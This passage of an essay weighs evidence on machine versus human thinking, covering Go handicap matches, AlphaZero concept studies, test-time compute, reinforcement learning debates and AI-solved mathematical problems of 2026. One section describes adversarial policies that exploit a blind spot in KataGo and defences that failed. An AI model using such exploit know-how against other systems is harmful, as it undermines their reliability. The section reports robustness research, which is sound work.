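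In Go, handicaps give another measure of the gap between humans and programs. Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to AlphaGo on even terms in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 0–3 a year later. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points at the start, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports.

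Ten years after AlphaGo, two stones and a large advantage in time were enough for Shin, the best human player, to win. A sceptic could fairly point to this result, but Go itself may limit how large a handicap any player can overcome. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need only three or four stones against a perfect opponent. If they were right, even an unlimited mind could not have given Shin a much larger handicap and still won. Games with such a limit can show that machines surpass people, but not how far a mind could surpass people at tasks without one.

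### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

An engine might win only because it makes fewer mistakes, without having any idea that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people lack. They represented a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the line of play AlphaZero rated best than along worse lines it had searched. For plans meant to avoid something, the pattern was consistently weaker along the best line.

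They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. They kept only the concepts that the weaker version did not already know and could learn, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games did.

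Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
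| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles correctly to 47 per cent. If the puzzles were independent trials, luck alone would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. There was no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, and Schut and colleagues accept that part of the improvement may have come from simply learning to look for stranger moves.

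In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this grandmaster had not seen the combination.

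The study is fairly good evidence that AlphaZero had found ideas that the best players had not yet reached. It is no evidence of ideas beyond human understanding and was unlikely to find any, since the researchers discarded whatever they could not teach to a weaker network and then tested the rest by teaching people. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts, but they saw only about four puzzles per concept in each round, which is too few to settle whether those concepts were beyond them. Deutsch could say that the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's ideas once they had seen them, but that would not rule out an ASI by results, which only has to find such ideas long before people do.

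Other studies have looked for human concepts inside chess networks. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many in AlphaZero, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar information in a form better suited to choosing a move than to describing a position.

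Go professionals have changed how they play since strong programs appeared. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" began to rise after 2008, around the time of earlier advances in computer Go, and peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory. It has since stayed close to the level in the program Leela Zero's games. Tension does not measure skill, since random moves produce even more of it for most of the game. But because professionals train with these programs, the timing suggests that people can adopt part of a superhuman style. Their error rate still climbs as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, so they have not fully mastered it.

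### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

People have also found serious weaknesses in Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The attack can work even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

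The attacking program beats KataGo but is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Jones notes that Elo ratings assume such cycles do not occur, so a high rating can hide a weakness of this kind.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues had attacker and defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and for the third they used a different type of neural network. The first defence worked well against the original attack, but new attackers beat all three. The table shows some of the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play.

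| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

More search helps but does not remove the problem. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that one attacker's success against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Nobody had repaired the weakness by May 2024, though KataGo has continued to train since then. Shin's victories in 2026 do not show whether the weakness remains, because he won by protecting his early lead.

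A sceptic can reasonably conclude that KataGo lacks the simple idea, which a novice learns in minutes, that a ring of stones can be in danger. Superhuman results in ordinary games do not guarantee good judgement in unusual ones, and a machine with such gaps would fall short of the broad reliability that ASI requires. But the gaps are not evidence of a limit on ability. Tseng and colleagues found that training a defence against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

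The comparison with people is also uneven because the attackers trained over a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. Nobody can train against a grandmaster this way, so people may have weaknesses that no opponent has had the chance to find. However, people do avoid the blunders that these attacks exploit.

### Perfect simulation and a clear score

DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn so much from playing itself because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. The rules never change, the effect of each move is exactly defined, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours of chess training. Medical researchers cannot learn this way, because no simulator accurately predicts what a new drug will do in a patient, and a trial may take years. Even when the trial ends, doctors may disagree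 about whether a longer life was worth the side effects.

A rough simulator can also make a search less reliable. Suppose a program compares a million possible drugs and picks the one with the highest predicted benefit. It will tend to pick a drug whose benefit the simulator overestimates, and comparing more drugs can make this worse. In chess, the rules at least guarantee that the game could reach the positions a program examines. In other domains, a faster search may not lead to better decisions without a better model of the world.

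## Experiments with language models given more time to think

Language models allow a fairly direct test of what speed alone adds to a mind. Researchers can let a trained model think a hundred times longer without changing it, then compare it with a better-trained model. The computation a trained model uses to answer is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

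### Repeated attempts

A language model writes one token at a time, with some randomness in each choice. It can use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that it reads back before answering. It can also attempt the question many times from scratch, without seeing its earlier attempts, after which a person or program picks one.

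*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems a model solves when it can make repeated attempts. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, tried to fix real faults in published software, and each project's own tests checked the repairs. With one attempt per fault, the model fixed 15.9 per cent. With 250 attempts, at least one repair worked for 56 per cent of the faults, an average gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. More attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent for about $11 in total, while one attempt with the stronger GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39.

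If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 63 per cent in 100 attempts and 95 per cent in 300. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it only to 0.01 per cent, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues found that a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. No model in the Pythia family solved any of them, even with 10,000 attempts.

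Combinatorial explosion affects this method directly. If a solution requires 20 correct choices and the model has an even chance of making each one, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every further choice doubles the number of attempts it needs. The measured curves look much gentler because each set of problems includes easy and hard ones, so each increase in attempts lets the model solve a few more.

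Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise the right answer. Software tests and proof checkers do this automatically, but most questions have no such check. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted a set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also selected answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting levels off because extra attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong.

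Better scoring can recover part of the loss. In September 2024 OpenAI reported results for its o1 model on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. The model solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 per cent by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a trained scorer chose among 1,000 attempts.

### Why some steps must follow one another

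Most language models are transformers, which send text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A single pass therefore takes the same number of successive steps whether the question is easy or hard. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass, with arithmetic of limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Enough processors working in parallel could solve these problems in a fixed number of steps, however large the input.

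A chain of thought gets around this limit because the network can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how a suitable transformer can imitate any computer program one step at a time by recording the program's state and memory in its tokens. With a chain of unlimited length, it can compute anything a computer can, including some problems that are provably too hard for one pass. For example, deciding who wins at chess on boards of any size can take exponentially many steps, far more than one pass performs.

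For chains of thought of practical length, the advantage depends on the widely believed conjecture that some problems with fast algorithms lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will produce them.

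Many short chains of reasoning can't always replace one long chain. In one task, two long strings have knots along them, and a shuffled list shows which knots are neighbours. Given one end of a string, a solver must tell which of two other ends belongs to the same string. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, analysed a simplified solver that looks up one knot's neighbours at a time. If each string has *L* links, *L* − 1 look-ups are always enough, but a solver limited to (*L* − 2)/2 look-ups is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. In their experiments with reasoning models, a majority vote over many chains did not help when the chains were too short.

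In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems require steps that must be done one after another. Their examples include predicting the paths of many colliding objects, where each collision determines what happens next. They accept that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or give a good enough approximation. For problems that need exponentially many steps, the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than having to do the steps in order.

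If they are right, ten minds running at 10,000 times human speed could finish some tasks long before 100,000 minds at human speed, although both groups do the same amount of thinking per year. Human research organisations can add people but cannot make any one person think much faster, so no amount of hiring would let them match a fast machine on such tasks.

### The cap on computation per token

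Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use the limits of a single pass to argue that there is a ceiling on what language models can do. Their argument is roughly this:

1. For an input of *N* tokens, a model performs about *N*<sup>2</sup>*d* operations, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The content of the question makes no difference. They measured one small model at 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens.
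2. Some tasks need more operations than this, such as those whose cost grows with the cube of the input's size or exponentially.
3. A model cannot correctly carry out a task in fewer operations than it requires.
4. Therefore models will fail at such tasks, and will also fail to check other models' answers to them.

The argument is sound for a single pass, but a model that writes a long answer makes a pass for every token. Sikka and Sikka reject this reply, arguing that each pass is still limited and that the budget for reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. The first point fails because a processor also performs only simple operations, and complex programs consist of many of them. Theorems about chains of thought establish the same thing for transformers. The second point is correct for tasks that really need exponentially many steps, but people cannot finish those either.

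Their examples are also weaker than they look. One is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method, which takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. If the question lists both matrices, *N* is at least 2*n*<sup>2</sup>, so by their own formula a single pass performs at least 4*n*<sup>4</sup> operations, more than the multiplication needs. Another is checking that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest. They assume a solver must do this without bounds or heuristics, but such bounds enabled researchers to solve the problem for 85,900 cities. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and a model that can run programs avoids the cap.

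### Apple's puzzles

Longer chains of reasoning help up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) made a model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more problems out of thirty, and then levelled off.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, studied the limits of longer reasoning using puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers compared models that write long chains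 of thought with versions that answer more directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when both had the same test-time compute. On large puzzles, both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

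In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the test design. Models lost marks for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution because the boat was too small. Some models also stopped listing moves to keep their answers short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

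Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They replied that lack of space could not explain the failures, since the first mistake in a 255-move solution typically came around move 40. They had ruled out programs because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

But early mistakes do not show that reasoning has broken down. If a model makes a mistake at a constant rate, however low, its chance of finishing falls steeply with each added disk:

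| Disks | Moves | Finishes if it errs once in 1,000 moves | Finishes if it errs once in 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost never | 4% |

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of combinatorial explosion in search, because each move is easy to work out and only the length of the solution grows exponentially. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would therefore solve puzzles with only about three more disks.

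Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a more realistic version of this explanation. They assumed that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens add up until one of them changes the output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the level of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong answers. For one choice of the second number, it simplifies to

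accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*<sup>2</sup>)</sup>,

where *r* is the noise and *c* the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50 but only 22 per cent at length 200, so a smooth build-up of errors can look like a collapse. The full formula fitted most of their results from three models on eight tasks, over about 200,000 questions, though it failed completely in one case.

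Repeated attempts can correct errors of this kind if each step is checked separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers asked separate copies of a model for an answer until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of four votes reduces the chance of any mistake in the solution to about 1 per cent. However, the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, and many real tasks don't come already divided.

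The river puzzle is better evidence for the sceptic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle, but it went wrong after about four moves in the river puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. Accumulated error does not explain such an early failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have had few examples to learn from. If so, it had partly learned solutions to familiar puzzles instead of a general way to solve new ones.

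Newer models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues take abrupt drops as a sign of brittle heuristics, because true algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. The table above casts doubt on that inference for long puzzles, though not for short ones. Accumulated error less easily explains their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. All six models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

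### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. This may only make existing abilities more reliable, in which case the original model could solve most of the same problems by trying repeatedly. If training adds abilities, the trained model can solve problems that the original could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

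In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

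Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises that rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the original 2 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original solves both almost every time, while the trained model still solves only one.

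Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so the model was not just guessing. They concluded that the original model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. However, copying the reasoning of a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

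Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the decline hides real gains. Training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot improve the 256-attempt score but does make the model's answers less varied. In one experiment, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth rounds of training, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the original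 model's.

This does not prove that training created new abilities, because the model may already have been able to solve the problems, but only rarely. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time.

Other work suggests that the result depends on what the model has already learned. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved both the single-attempt and 32-attempt scores when it started from a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems most at risk are those the original model solves only occasionally, and that leaving its behaviour on them unchanged is a simple safeguard.

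Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that covers both sides. They first trained small networks to recognise images, with some classes much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. The networks kept relying on what they had learned early and were slow to improve on the rare classes. Concentrating the training on those classes helped at first, but the networks eventually forgot the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models. They argue that training on hard problems can extend a model's abilities in unfamiliar subjects, where it has little to forget, but that in well-practised subjects such as mathematics, forgetting can hide the gain.

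*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence for the sceptical side. It concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. If quality of thought is what a mind can solve in a feasible number of steps, then raising the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in two improves quality, even though the chance was never zero. Yue and colleagues' results show that much of the training they tested produced a smaller improvement, since the original models needed only hundreds of attempts. Their results do not show that reinforcement learning can't achieve more, and AlphaZero used it to go from random moves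 to superhuman chess.

### The change between model generations

Better-trained models have improved quickly on tasks where earlier ones almost always failed. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a system to work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that when the test launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

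The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows how much a score can depend on how people use the model. The larger improvement since March is harder to attribute to one cause, because newer models may have better training, longer reasoning and more practice on similar tasks. It still shows that the failures in March did not reveal a lasting limit on language models. But because people could already solve every environment, even a perfect score would not be evidence of superhuman thinking.

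METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

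Part of this growth may come from reliability. If a task were a series of independent hours of work and any mistake ruined it, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour, and a model with a 27-hour horizon about a 2.5 per cent chance. In real tasks, though, a model can notice a mistake and go back to correct it. Even so, a newer model could have a much longer horizon than an earlier one by making fewer mistakes, without having any idea that the earlier model could not have had.

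A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows at the same rate. They point out that progress would be slow if each equal step in ability required multiplying the computing power, and exponential if ability grew in proportion to it. Recent progress is closer to proportional when measured by time horizons, but it could look much slower when measured in percentages or Elo points.

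METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Genewein and colleagues' test for ASI sets a much higher standard, since it requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts. A time horizon depends on how long people take to complete a task, so it cannot measure performance on a problem that nobody has solved.

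## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of mathematical problems that no person had solved. A machine might do this by trying far more possibilities than a mathematician has time for, or by finding a better idea. The difference matters to the dispute over ASI because a sceptic can accept that machines search faster than people, by any margin, and still deny that they think better.

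### Signs of a better idea

A new concept or a link between previously unconnected fields is good evidence of an idea, because more work with the old tools would not have produced it. A short proof of a statement that many people had tried to prove is also good evidence, because they would not have missed a proof of a few pages for lack of stamina.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026)? According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts called the model's method "clever" and "elegant". The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself (quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped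 humans*, 2026).

Specialists may learn little from a proof if its main idea is hard to find. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof that explains routine preliminaries in detail but introduces its crucial step, a way of aligning many quantum states with one another, deep in the paper and without comment. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She thinks OpenAI's preprints don't meet this standard.

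It is harder to judge whether people would have found a result with more time. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, worked on 67 problems, and suggests that an expert might have matched any one of its results in a few months. At three months each, the 67 problems would take one expert nearly 17 years. Results like these are evidence of speed and breadth, but not of thinking beyond an expert's ability.

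On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which they convert very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even 20 million tokens are enough for only a thousand drafts of a 20,000-token proof. That is far too few to find such a proof by writing random texts, so the results must have depended mostly on the model's judgement about what to try. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so most were not lucky finds of single exceptions.

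The model's successes are evidence of good heuristics, but a good heuristic can be a way of choosing which established method to apply. The model also failed on more than 90% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, so the ones it solved may be those that happened to suit its methods.

### The local smoothing conjecture

Waves on a pond can converge on a point and briefly form a high peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that the most extreme focusing of waves is always brief, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the Kakeya conjecture it must have the same dimension as the space around it.

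Mathematicians had made slow progress on the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. An OpenAI model then proved local smoothing in every dimension, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a version in Lean the next day. *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) notes that the three-dimensional theorem became a special case within about a year and a half.

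The key step was what OpenAI describes as a new auxiliary partial differential equation, meaning one that is not part of the original problem but helps to solve it. This is fairly strong evidence of an idea, because no search through cases can cover infinitely many dimensions, and mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without finding an argument that did. However, specialists still have to work out how far the equation departs from earlier methods, and OpenAI itself calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

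### The equations of fluid flow

AI-assisted work on fluids in the same autumn relied more on human plans. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations describe an idealised fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. One version of the question allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as gravity or a propeller does.

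In September Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed with AI help that a smooth force can make the Euler equations blow up. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that they had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a known flow and add small, fine ripples in one place.
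2. Let the larger flow amplify the ripples exponentially while they hardly affect it in return.
3. Arrange the timing so that the ripples take over just before the blow-up, then add still finer ripples to them and repeat.

Earlier versions of this approach needed a force that was not smooth. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows one of the expected routes. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

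People already had the plans for both proofs, so they might well have completed them eventually. OpenAI had announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they were not learning much from it. Shortly before that, Tao (2026) had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He saw little direct practical value in the answer because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work.

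### Linear programming and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A factory that must decide how much of each product to make from limited supplies faces a linear programming problem. Its possible plans form a polyhedron, a flat-faced solid that may have thousands of dimensions, and at least one corner of the polyhedron is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. It is usually quick, but nobody had found a version that is quick in every case. Since 1979 mathematicians have known other methods that are always fast in one sense, but these need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. A "strongly polynomial" algorithm would avoid this dependence on the number of digits.

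The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path along its edges, with the number of edges in the path no greater than a fixed power of the number of faces. Warren Hirsch had proposed a much stricter limit in 1957. Francisco Santos refuted that limit in 2010, but his result left the looser conjecture open.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm and settling the conjecture the two big open problems in optimisation.

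The disproof also helps explain why the first problem had been so hard. When two corners are too far apart, no rule for choosing edges can make the walk between them short. Researchers had spent decades looking for a version of the simplex method that is fast from every starting corner, and no such version exists. A computer could not have disproved the conjecture by testing polyhedra one at a time, because any single polyhedron is consistent with some fixed power. The disproof needed an infinite family of polyhedra and an argument that covers them all.

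### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and before its proof many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number *x* had an independent probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the expected number by little more than √*n*. For instance, there are about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> primes up to 10<sup>20</sup>, and the best version of this estimate is wrong by only about 220 million. In its original form, the hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line.

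According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), its AI model Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but drew on earlier human research to raise the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. In October, as Aaronson mentions, an AI proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

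*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the argument in outline:

1. Number theory supplies an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The sums stay below roughly √*x* at every point *x* of some very distant stretches of the number line, each running from a number *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>.
2. A zero to the right of the line would conflict with this limit in a distant enough stretch, so there are no such zeros.
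3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

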